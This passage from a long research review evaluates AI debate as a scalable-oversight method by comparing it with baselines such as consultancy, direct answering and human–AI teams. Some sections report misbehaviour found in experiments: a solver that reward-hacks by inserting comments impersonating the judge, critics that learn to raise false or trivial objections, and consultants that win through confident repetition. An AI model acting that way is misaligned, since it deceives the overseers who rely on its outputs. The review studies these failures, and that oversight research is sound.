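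The share of the gap that debate recovers also has the same limitation as the unaided score it starts from. It can be high even if the arguments contribute nothing. If an AI judge does better with quotations alone than with the full debate, the quotations alone recover more than 62% of the gap.

### Giving the judge both sides without a debate

Arnesen and colleagues built stronger versions of consultancy to find out why debate outperforms it. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B either to win debates or to persuade a judge as a lone consultant. They also trained the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, because the untrained version agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. They tested on 433 questions, with two speeches from each debater or consultant.

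In ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluates the consultancy for each answer separately, and a program averages the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultancies side by side. The consultants never see each other's arguments in either version.

| Condition | Judge accuracy | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | – |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | A case for the other answer |
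| Double consultancy | 75% | Both cases read together |
| Debate | 77% | Replies, and training against an opponent |

Debate scored nine points higher than single consultancy but only two points higher than double consultancy. Together with the earlier experiments, these baselines make it possible to test whether debate's success comes from the evidence, from seeing both sides, or from rebuttal.

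The right baseline gives the judge the debaters' quotations without their arguments. Parrish and colleagues tested this baseline with human judges, and Khan and colleagues tested it with an AI judge. In both cases, judges did at least as well with the quotations alone as with the quotations and arguments together, so the quotations can account for the gain over an unaided judge in those experiments.

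Comparing single with double consultancy is an imperfect test of the benefit of seeing both sides, because double consultancy has twice as many speeches and some of the seven-point difference could come from the extra quotations. The three-point difference between ensembled and double consultancy is a cleaner measure of the benefit of reading the two cases together, because both use the same kind and number of speeches.

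Double consultancy is the natural baseline for measuring the effect of rebuttal, since its two consultants can't respond to each other. Debate beat it by only two points, and even that lead may not come from rebuttal, because the debaters had trained against an opponent while the consultants in all three baselines had trained alone.

Arnesen and colleagues separated the effect of training from the effect of rebuttal by limiting each side to one speech. Nobody can reply in a one-speech debate, so the judge sees the same format as in double consultancy. The judge was just as accurate with these short debates as with longer ones. Early in training, the judge was equally accurate with debaters and consultants. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the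 final consultant. In this experiment, then, the advantage that debate still has over double consultancy seems to come from practising against an opponent.

By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that change was barely significant, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. This suggests that a lone consultant can learn to win with confident, repetitive claims that would look weak next to a well-supported opposing case.

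Rebuttal may still matter with better debaters or on harder questions. An 8-billion-parameter model may not write useful replies. On questions where the debate model would have picked the wrong answer at the start of training, debate scored 65.7% and double consultancy 62.0%. On the other questions they scored almost the same (82.5% and 82.2%). In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, a quarter of the judges' mistakes came in debates that the judges had ended after one round, before either side could answer the other. But these experiments did not include double consultancy with human experts, so the ten-point lead of human debate over single consultancy could come from seeing both sides, from rebuttal, or from both.

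### Whether double consultancy is too strong a baseline

A defender of debate could object that double consultancy already includes much of what makes debate work, because a judge still hears opposing cases.

The objection is right if the claim being tested is that a judge does better with a case for each answer than with one expert. Double consultancy also gives the judge a case for each answer, so a tie with debate would support the claim. Single consultancy is then the better baseline, provided that it allows as much text and quotation as debate. The objection is wrong if the claim is that debaters expose each other's lies, which the original proposal by Irving and colleagues depends on. Double consultancy is the correct baseline for that claim because it differs from debate only in giving the experts no chance to expose each other's lies.

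Another reply, which Julian Michael made in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, is that today's scores matter less than how they change as debaters improve. Debate is meant for more capable systems than today's, so a method that is two points ahead of the baseline now but gets worse with stronger models would be useless, while one that is only level now but gets better might be worth having.

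The trends do favour debate over consultancy. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants did. Arnesen and colleagues found that debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four points, while consultancy training made no clear difference. When Michael and colleagues used skilled people instead of GPT-4 to argue, judge accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy, although people differ from GPT-4 in more than skill. Kenton and colleagues found positive results on reading comprehension, but weaker ones on other tasks.

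However, a trend in accuracy needs a baseline as much as a single accuracy figure does. Accuracy fell with stronger consultants partly because the judge agreed too readily, and it did not fall when Arnesen and colleagues trained the judge. Stronger debaters also learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, so accuracy could have risen with them because the judge saw more evidence. One could test this by holding the number of quoted words fixed throughout training, or by showing the judge only the quotations at each stage. If accuracy rose with the full debates but not with the quotations alone, the arguments would have to be responsible.

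The trends also cover a narrow range of skill. Four points from training one small model can't show what would happen with a much stronger dishonest debater. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their human debaters may have missed effective dishonest strategies, and that finding them would require putting far more pressure on debaters to win.

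## Debate before a judge who can see the whole problem

In the hidden-text experiments, an unaided AI judge could do little better than guess, because the answer was in a story it had never read. In many tasks that people might want debate for, the judge can see the whole problem. Someone reviewing a program, for example, usually has all the code and lacks only the skill or time to check it.

Direct question answering is a much stronger baseline when the judge can see everything the debaters see. The judge can work on the problem alone, and debaters can talk the judge out of a right answer. Suppose a judge gets 75% of questions right alone, 74% after a debate and 65% after a consultancy. Debate beats consultancy by nine points, but the judge is still one point more accurate alone.

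### Results by type of task

Kenton and colleagues tested this on nine sets of questions. They used 128 questions from each set and kept two answer options per question. Three sets were reading tasks with an article that only the debaters could see. Five were "closed" tasks, including school maths, logic puzzles and graduate-level science, and one combined text with images. In these last six sets, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued in every debate and consultancy and was also one of the four models that served as judges.

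Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. The comparison with direct question answering was less favourable. On the reading tasks, three of the four judges did better with a debate than with no help, but all four did best when they simply had the article. On the closed tasks, the result depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with direct question answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
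| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

On the questions with images, debate and direct question answering didn't differ significantly, and consultancy was worse than both.

Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the two middle rows because they think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate had a small benefit or none on these tasks. If consultancy had been the only baseline, debate would have appeared to help everywhere.

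The direct baseline may have been weaker than necessary. By default, the judges answered without writing out any reasoning, though in a debate they could read the debaters' reasoning. When Kenton and colleagues let judges reason first, accuracy usually fell or stayed about the same. They suspect that judges who reasoned for themselves ignored better reasoning from the debaters. That explanation can't apply to a judge working alone, so it would be useful to see results for direct question answering with and without written reasoning, particularly in maths.

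They also say the baseline may have had an unfair advantage, because developers train and test models largely on answering questions directly, and judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task. Training the judge on debates could correct this, but for a fair comparison, the unaided judge would then need equivalent practice at answering questions.

### Using the judge's own first answer

An experimenter can also get the unaided baseline from the same judges by asking them to answer both before and after the debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this with pairs of true and false claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments.

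| Human judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the debate group improved significantly. But it started ten points below the consultancy group, and below the 50% that guessing would give, before anyone had read an argument. Debate leads consultancy by 18.8 points if we compare improvements and by 8.9 if we compare final scores. The real advantage is probably between the two, since some of the debate group's improvement may be recovery from an unluckily low start.

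Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges probably knew many of the facts already, so there were few mistakes for debate to correct and many right answers it could change to wrong ones.

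### Whether the consultant should choose its answer

Consultancy, in which a model must defend a randomly assigned answer, is easier for debate to beat when the judge can see the whole problem. A judge who scores 70% alone would drop to 50% by believing every consultant. Fabien Roger argued in a 2024 post, *Open consultancy*, that this comparison is too weak. He proposed letting the model choose which answer to defend, as it would if someone asked it for advice.

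Akbir Khan, who led one of the hidden-text experiments, replied that arguments gain from being set against each other. That is a reason to expect debate to work, but it doesn't make the assigned consultant a better baseline. If the contrast between arguments helps, debate should also beat a consultant who chooses freely. The same discussion included a suggestion that ordinary consultancy may serve as a "debugging baseline", which seems sensible. If debate can't beat a consultant who is wrong half the time, the prompts or the judge may be at fault, but a win is weak evidence that anyone should use debate.

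Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy without generating new arguments. They asked the consultant model which answer it would give, then discarded every consultancy in which it had argued for a different answer. For open debate, they kept all the existing debates and labelled the debater defending the model's preferred answer the protagonist, so overall accuracy should be the same as in ordinary debate.

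The model preferred the right answer on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of the questions with images. A judge who always believed it would get those scores. On the reading tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

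Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges agree with an open consultant more often because it faces no opponent of equal strength. This helps when the consultant is right and hurts when it is wrong. If the model chooses the right answer with probability q, the judge's accuracy is

qa + (1 − q)b

where a is the judge's accuracy when the model is right and b is its accuracy when the model is wrong. Take q = 0.84 and suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.95 and b is 0.15 in open consultancy, while in open debate a is 0.90 and b is 0.40:

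open consultancy: 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.15 = 0.822

open debate: 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.40 = 0.820

The overall scores are almost equal, but the judge catches 40% of the model's mistakes in the debate and only 15% in the consultancy. Kenton and colleagues also found that judges in open debate were much better at rejecting a wrong choice and somewhat worse at accepting a right one. For people who want to supervise a model they can't fully trust, catching its mistakes may matter more than overall accuracy. The fair comparison is still open consultancy, with accuracy reported separately for the model's right and wrong choices.

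### Measuring the reward for honesty

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that judge accuracy relative to consultancy is the wrong measure. They imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. In a small test on GSM8K questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would be more than 90% accurate without supervising the model. Assigning the consultant a random answer avoids this problem, but then debate's advantage over consultancy may show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time.

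Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much more a model gains by arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one:

agent score difference = log h − log d

Here h is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after the model has argued for it, and d is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the model has argued for it. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they needn't add up to one. If h is 0.8 and d is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. With OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, which is the right score for a procedure that rewards lies as much as the truth.

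The measure also works for an unaided judge. If the judge assigns probability p to the right answer, a model rewarded for agreeing with the judge earns log p for the right answer and log(1 − p) for the wrong one. The measure can therefore put debate, consultancy and direct question answering on the same scale.

For a consultant with a randomly assigned answer, however, accuracy already contains much of this information. The earlier formula for a judge's accuracy in consultancy also gives the average probability of the right answer, and it can be rewritten:

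½h + ½(1 − d) = ½ + ½(h − d)

This depends only on h − d, the score difference without the logarithms. The same formula holds for debate, where d = 1 − h because the judge divides its belief between two opposing debaters. Average probability therefore ranks debate and assigned consultancy in the same order as h − d. The logarithms can change the ranking, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replace them in practice with a squared-error score, and the formula they print for it simplifies to 2(h − d). Their objection matters more for open consultancy, where measuring accuracy counts a model's existing honesty as a benefit of the supervision.

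In their own experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that debate had the highest agent score difference and consultancy scored below the unaided judge. A single argument that the judge couldn't question did better than consultancy but no better than the unaided judge. The researchers think conversation with the consultant made the judge easier to mislead. The experiment used only 100 maths questions and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, and some of the arguing models had a calculator that the judge lacked. It also relied on models that were told to lie, which may lie less effectively than models trained to deceive.

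### Adding one kind of help at a time

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoided assigned positions altogether. A proposer writes its own solution to a problem, and a critic, which is another copy of the same model, decides whether to agree with it. The judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. They compared five conditions:

| Condition | What the judge receives |
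|---|---|
| Direct question answering | The problem, which the judge must solve |
| Opening-only consultancy | The problem and the proposed solution |
| Consultancy | The same, plus speeches defending the solution |
| Opening-only debate | The problem, the solution and the critic's opening |
| Debate | The same, plus later speeches from both sides |

The first condition measures how hard the problems are for the judge. In the other four, the proposed solution stays the same, so a change in the judge's score must come from the extra material or from chance. Comparing the two opening-only conditions shows the effect of a critique, and comparing the two debate conditions shows the effect of the later speeches.

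The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. F1 combines precision (how often a verdict is right when the judge gives it) with recall (the share of cases deserving the verdict that receive it). If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.43, because it never catches a wrong solution.

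| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points of macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant. The last two are close to zero, and the experiment was large enough that a gain of more than about three to five points is unlikely. When debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions that they rejected hardly changed.

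The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen models depended heavily on a weak baseline. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before reaching a verdict. Elasky and colleagues repeated the judging with simpler instructions, and with the 122-billion-parameter model as judge:

| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
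| 35 billion, original | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| 35 billion, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 |
| 122 billion, original | 0.805 | 0.837 |
| 122 billion, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 |

Simpler instructions cut debate's lead over consultancy from 14.0 points to 7.3. With the larger judge, the lead was 3.3 points under the original instructions and about 2 under the simpler ones. Debate's score varied by less than 1.5 points, so nearly all of the change came from the consultancy baseline. The original instructions, which were meant to make the judge careful, had made it reject too many correct solutions when there was no critic.

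Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points the safer estimate for this pairing, which puts the three gains between 7 and 16 points. They didn't repeat the puzzles with simpler instructions, so those two gains might shrink as well.

### What the critic has to add

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that separated the three successful pairings from the other two. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims.

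The debating model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, but debate succeeded in only three. In the other two, the judges could already classify solutions about as well as the critic, and they did less of their own checking when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. In the three successful pairings, the judge had done so in at least 88% of both.

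*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments, describes a problem about whether a tree with n nodes can have a given sum of subtree sizes. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only sums below n. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a case where the program would fail, the judge checked the claim and rejected the program. In a gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly noticed that a program failed when n was zero, but the judge wrongly claimed that the code had a special rule for zero and dismissed the objection.

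Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so these experiments can't show which one matters more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. With only five pairings, the models' general ability could explain the difference in results almost as well as the two conditions.

The results also suggest a stronger baseline, which is to accept the critic's verdict without using a judge. In the successful pairings, this would have worked about as well, because judges who saw the critic scored within three points of the critic's own verdicts. In practice, people might want a judge because they don't trust the stronger model, but these critics could agree or disagree freely and weren't rewarded in training for misleading anyone. To show that the judge protects against a bad critic, an experiment would need critics that try to deceive the judge, and its baselines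 would need to include the critic's verdict alone.

### When the gain comes from one critique

Removing the later speeches made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in opening-only and full debate on 94% to 99% of the problems. One critique produced essentially all of the gain. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant effect from cutting their debates from three rounds to one, although their one-round debates still had an argument from each side.

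The evidence therefore supports the claim that an independent critique helps some weak judges, provided that the critic knows something useful and the judge checks what the critic says. This is narrower than the claim that debate helps a weak judge. In debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, a debater can expose a misleading argument by replying to it. Without replies, a critic can expose a fault in the solution, but nobody can expose a fault in the critique. The right baseline for testing whether exchanging arguments helps is opening-only debate, and full debate didn't beat it.

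A claim about critique needs different baselines. The proposer could criticise its own solution, which would show whether a separate critic is necessary, or the judge could check the solution using the critic's token budget. The five conditions include neither. Elasky and colleagues tested adding a second consultant, which wrote and defended another solution. Compared with single consultancy, this made no significant difference for one Qwen pairing and lowered the score by 5.6 points for the other. But the second consultant's job was to defend its own solution, not to look for mistakes in the first.

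### Baselines for debate as a training method

Debate could also help by changing what a model learns. The experiments above can't measure this effect because they don't train the debaters. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback with a judge model. The trained model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving problems, which researchers call reward hacking.

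Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether the final answer was correct. In debate training, the same model also learned to play a critic, whose short critique the judge read before deciding. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

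This baseline avoids the dispute over consultancy because the experimenters don't have to decide how often a lone model should argue for a wrong answer. They can see from training whether it learns to mislead. The baseline is also what a developer would probably do without debate. A third training run, which rewarded the model according to the answer key, gave an approximate upper limit.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on unseen problems |
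|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its highest level with debate but fell with the baseline as training continued. The lone solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to whether the answers were correct. Without an answer key, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method that holds its accuracy is useful even if its best score is only two points higher.

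The comparison doesn't completely isolate the critic's effect. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of the baseline's. Only about half of the debate training went into writing solutions. The solver therefore had less opportunity to learn in general, including how to fool the judge. The missing baseline is a lone solver with the same low learning rate and the same amount of practice at writing solutions.

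Other results suggest that slower learning isn't the whole explanation. The critic's strategy changed during training, and early trials with a critic that didn't learn did no better than the baseline. The researchers also tried two ways of helping the judge without a debate. One gave the judge two solutions to compare, with the total number of judgments matched to a baseline, and the other made the solver write short numbered steps. Both performed worse than ordinary RLAIF, which suggests that baseline is reasonably hard to improve on.

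They also tested a rebuttal from the solver, using a judge they had weakened by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Training with a rebuttal kept this judge more reliable than training with a critique alone, and it also led to higher solution accuracy. This is better evidence that an exchange of arguments helps than the test-time results are, because the baseline already includes a critic. However, adding the rebuttal reduced the share of training spent on solutions from a half to a third, so slower learning could again explain some of the difference. The rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge.

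A critic can also learn to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques. The researchers then limited critiques to 50–150 words. Critics still learned to raise trivial objections to correct solutions, which their instructions told them to confirm, because their reward depended only on making the solver lose.

Wells and colleagues ran a 2026 experiment that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe as similar to their own. It also compared debate training with a lone solver and with training on an answer key. They found that debate training made solutions more accurate while the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues started with a model that already solved most of their easier problems, and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The two experiments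 also used different models, so it isn't clear why their results on misleading the judge conflict. Both baselines isolate the effect of adding other players to training, but a gain in solution accuracy over a lone solver doesn't show that the judge has become harder to fool.

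## Human–AI teams and AI panels compared with their best member

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, weak judges improved when they could read a strong critic's objections, but they did only about as well as the critic's own verdict. Any team can similarly beat its weakest member and still lose to its strongest member working alone.

Suppose a person finds 40% of the bugs in a set of programs, an AI model finds 70%, and the two together find 60%. The team beats the person by 20 points and trails the model by 10. The best-member baseline is the score of whichever member does best alone. Writing H for the person's score, A for the model's and T for the team's, the gain over the best member is

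T − max(H, A)

Measuring it requires three conditions: the person alone, the AI alone, and both together. Without the AI-alone condition, an experiment would show only the 20-point gain.

The best-member baseline is slightly too high if the experimenter picks the best member from the same results used in the comparison, because the top score is partly luck. If two members each have a true accuracy of 70% and independently answer 100 questions, the higher of their two scores will average about 72.6%. The experimenter can avoid this bias by choosing the best member on one set of questions and running the comparison on another.

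### People with AI critiques

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment with two of the three arms. People were asked to list the faults in short summaries, and the writers of some summaries had deliberately hidden a flaw. People working alone found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, and people who could also see eight critiques from a model found it 45% of the time.

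Without an AI-alone arm, nobody can tell what the people contributed. If the eight critiques mentioned the hidden flaw more than 45% of the time, people discarded some correct criticisms, whereas a lower rate would mean that people found flaws the model had missed. Assisted people took most of the faults they listed straight from the model and edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used, so they mainly selected critiques. They may have selected well, since the summaries' writers judged 71% of the listed faults valid with assistance and 73% without. The share of the model's unselected critiques that were valid is missing, but someone could still work it out from the critiques that Saunders and colleagues released.

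*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared code reviews by an AI alone, by humans alone and by human–AI teams. The AI was CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to find faults in code. The humans were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each review. In the team condition, the contractor started from CriticGPT's review and could delete, edit or add comments.

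The model caught many more of the bugs that contractors had inserted on purpose than people working alone did. Teams of a person and the model caught about as many of these bugs as the model alone, which was their best member on this measure, but they reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

A model alone can also raise fewer false alarms by writing a shorter review, so one AI-alone score isn't enough to compare it with a human–AI team. McAleese and colleagues varied the length of the model's reviews and measured how real and false findings increased together. They report that teams achieved a better tradeoff between the two than the model alone, which is stronger evidence for the team than beating the model at one review length.

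The choice of bugs can also determine which member looks best. The contractors who inserted bugs were supposed to check that a critic model missed each one in at least one of three attempts, which made the set harder for models. A second set contained bugs that a person had already caught in ordinary work, so it was easier for people.

Another baseline pools two separate reviews. If the person and the model in the invented example find bugs independently, at least one of them finds a given bug with probability

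1 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.82

Pooling does 22 points better than the team, though it also collects both sides' false alarms. The gap shows what a team can lose when the person starts from a finished review. In the CriticGPT experiment, contractors added their own comments less often than they kept or deleted the model's. Both experiments used old models, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

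### A meta-analysis with all three arms

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included an experiment only if it measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

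The choice of baseline reversed the result in the same experiments: human–AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. They also did worse on decisions than on creating content. A simple calculation shows why decisions are difficult for a person working with a more accurate system. On a question with two options, overruling the AI turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. If the person overrules a share o of the AI's answers, and a share w of those were wrong, accuracy changes by

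o(2w − 1)

A person who overrules some of an AI's answers improves accuracy only if more than half of those answers were wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, overruling a random tenth of its answers lowers accuracy by eight percentage points.

The search ended before most current models were released, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that publication bias may affect the average. Many of the experiments probably also identified the best member from the same scores used in the comparison, which makes the baseline a little too high. These limitations do not explain why the combinations did so much better when compared with people alone.

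### Testing a before-and-after comparison

Carro and colleagues (see the previous section) used each judge's first answer as the baseline. The 92 judges who read a debate improved significantly, by 16.3 points (p = 0.028), but the 80 who had a consultancy did not improve significantly (p = 1.0).

Neither p-value compares debate with consultancy, so they don't show that debate worked better. This is easier to see in the results for Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge. Its accuracy fell by 7.8 points after consultancy (p = 0.041) and by 6.3 points after debate (p = 0.068). Only the first fall is significant by the usual threshold, but the two differ by just 1.5 points.

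The published counts of people who changed their answers allow a rough direct test for the human judges:

| Debate compared with consultancy | Difference | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | 18.8 points | 2 to 36 | 0.03 |
| Final accuracy | 8.9 points | −6 to 24 | 0.24 |

The rows disagree because the debate group started low. The p-values are also not corrected for multiple tests, and 0.03 would not remain significant after a strict correction.

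In the same study, two more groups read debates and answered again before joining a discussion, so up to that point they had done the same task as the original 92 people. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 people and from 50.5% to 54.3% in another of 105. Across all 324 people, it rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This improvement of 10.2 points is smaller than the original group's 16.3, but it is more certain, with an interval of roughly 5 to 16 points.

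The larger debate group is ahead of the consultancy group by 12.7 points on change and by 9.9 on final accuracy, with p around 0.1 for both. The low start had inflated the first estimate. Debate very probably helped these readers, but the evidence that it helped more than consultancy is weaker, mainly because only 80 people received consultancy.

Another weakness of a before-and-after design is that people may change their answers simply because they are asked twice. A control group could test for this by reading something unrelated and then answering again. The consultancy group partly serves as this control. In that group, 42.5% of people changed their answers but accuracy hardly moved, so reconsidering alone doesn't seem to make people more accurate.

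### Right answers kept and wrong answers corrected

In a larger experiment with the same design, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued with access to relevant sources. Initial accuracy was nearly the same for debate and consultancy. It rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Debate led by 8.3 percentage points on change in accuracy and by 10.1 on final accuracy. A direct test of the difference in final accuracy found it significant (p < 0.01).

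Their figures and those of Carro and colleagues also make it possible to separate the people who were right at first from those who were wrong:

| | Right at first and still right | Wrong at first and then right |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate (324 people) | 84% | 35% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 56% | 41% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 85% | 45% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 69% | 46% |

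In both experiments, debate corrected no more mistakes than consultancy did. Debate's advantage came entirely from people who started with the right answer and kept it.

Much of that advantage depends on how often the consultant argues for the wrong answer. In the COVID-19 experiment, people who were right at first kept their answer 49.3% of the time when the consultant argued against it. When the consultant was right and the person was wrong, the person came round 74.7% of the time, far more often than after a debate. Overall, people were right 83.9% of the time after hearing a correct consultant and 37.4% after hearing an incorrect one. If the consultant is right with probability q, their expected accuracy is

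0.839q + 0.374(1 − q)

This equals debate's 70.1% when q is about 0.70. The experiment did not include open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer. If such a consultant were right 80% of the time and people responded to it as they did to the assigned consultant, their accuracy would be 74.6%. An 80% rate seems plausible because GPT-4o had sources to consult.

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's lead over consultancy was larger among people with mainstream views (15.2 points) than among sceptics (4.7 points). The baseline also explains this difference. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points, while consultancy lowered the mainstream group's by 7.5 points and raised the sceptics' by 5.0. The lead was significant in the mainstream group (p < 0.01) but not among sceptics (p = 0.2), and a direct test found no significant difference in the effect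 between the groups (p = 0.13).

### AI judges on the same claims

Neither experiment shows that a person with a debate is the most accurate judge available. On the claims about science and technology, the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested averaged 79.6% accuracy without a debate, while people reached 58.6% after one. Someone who only wanted the right answer would do better to ask a model. Debate is meant for models that people can't simply trust, so the AI judges' higher score doesn't invalidate the method, but it limits what the human improvement can show about accuracy.

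On the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o scored 69.8% as a judge after a debate, about the same as people. When Rahman and colleagues told it to play particular participants, and the debaters knew which, it scored 78.5%. Every judge in this comparison had either a debate or a consultancy, so the results can't show how accurate GPT-4o would have been without help. Debate's largest lead over consultancy was 19 points, with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the judge. It scored 70.7% after debate and about 52%, close to chance, after consultancy.

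On the science claims, debate had mixed effects on AI judges, as the previous section described. The three small open-weight models did worst, all losing between 10 and 25 points of accuracy.

The small models lost much of their accuracy because they preferred whichever argument came first. Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.4% before the debate. Afterwards, it scored 83.3% when the right side spoke first and 42.4% when that side spoke second. Gemma 3 4B scored 67.7% and 27.3% in the same two conditions. Carro and colleagues showed every debate in both orders, so this preference lowered the average. If the right side had always spoken first, debate would have appeared to help Llama.

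### Votes and discussions among judges

Since people and models make different mistakes, a panel might do better than a single judge. Carro and colleagues grouped 216 of their human judges into 72 panels of three and took a majority vote in each. The vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, a rise of 19.4 points. Accuracy among the 324 individual judges rose by 10.2 points.

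This makes voting look more powerful than it was. A vote between two options lowers accuracy when the voters are right less than half the time and raises it when they are right more often. So when individual accuracy rises from 48.5% to 58.6%, the accuracy of a vote of three independent judges rises from about 47.7% to 62.8%, a gain of 15 points from the same debates. The baseline for measuring what voting adds should be individual judges after the debate. They scored 58.6%, and the vote scored 62.5%, about four points higher. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the score to 65.3%, a difference of two groups out of 72.

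Discussion had less effect on accuracy. The 127 people who talked in small groups were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Their accuracy before the discussion is a good baseline because they had already read the same debates.

In other groups, one person talked with two AI judges, one instructed to hold a true general belief about the topic and the other a false one. People's accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that chance could explain. They would have done much better by copying the AI judge with the true belief, which had been right 98.8% of the time just before the discussion, but they had no way of knowing which one that was. A best-member baseline is a realistic alternative only if someone can identify the best member in advance.

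The researchers also ran panels made up entirely of AI judges, again giving some of them true beliefs and others false ones. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the final scores were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One judge | 50.8% |
| Majority vote | 53.8% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 55.3% |
| Discussion | 50.0% |
| Discussion until the panel agrees | 44.0% |

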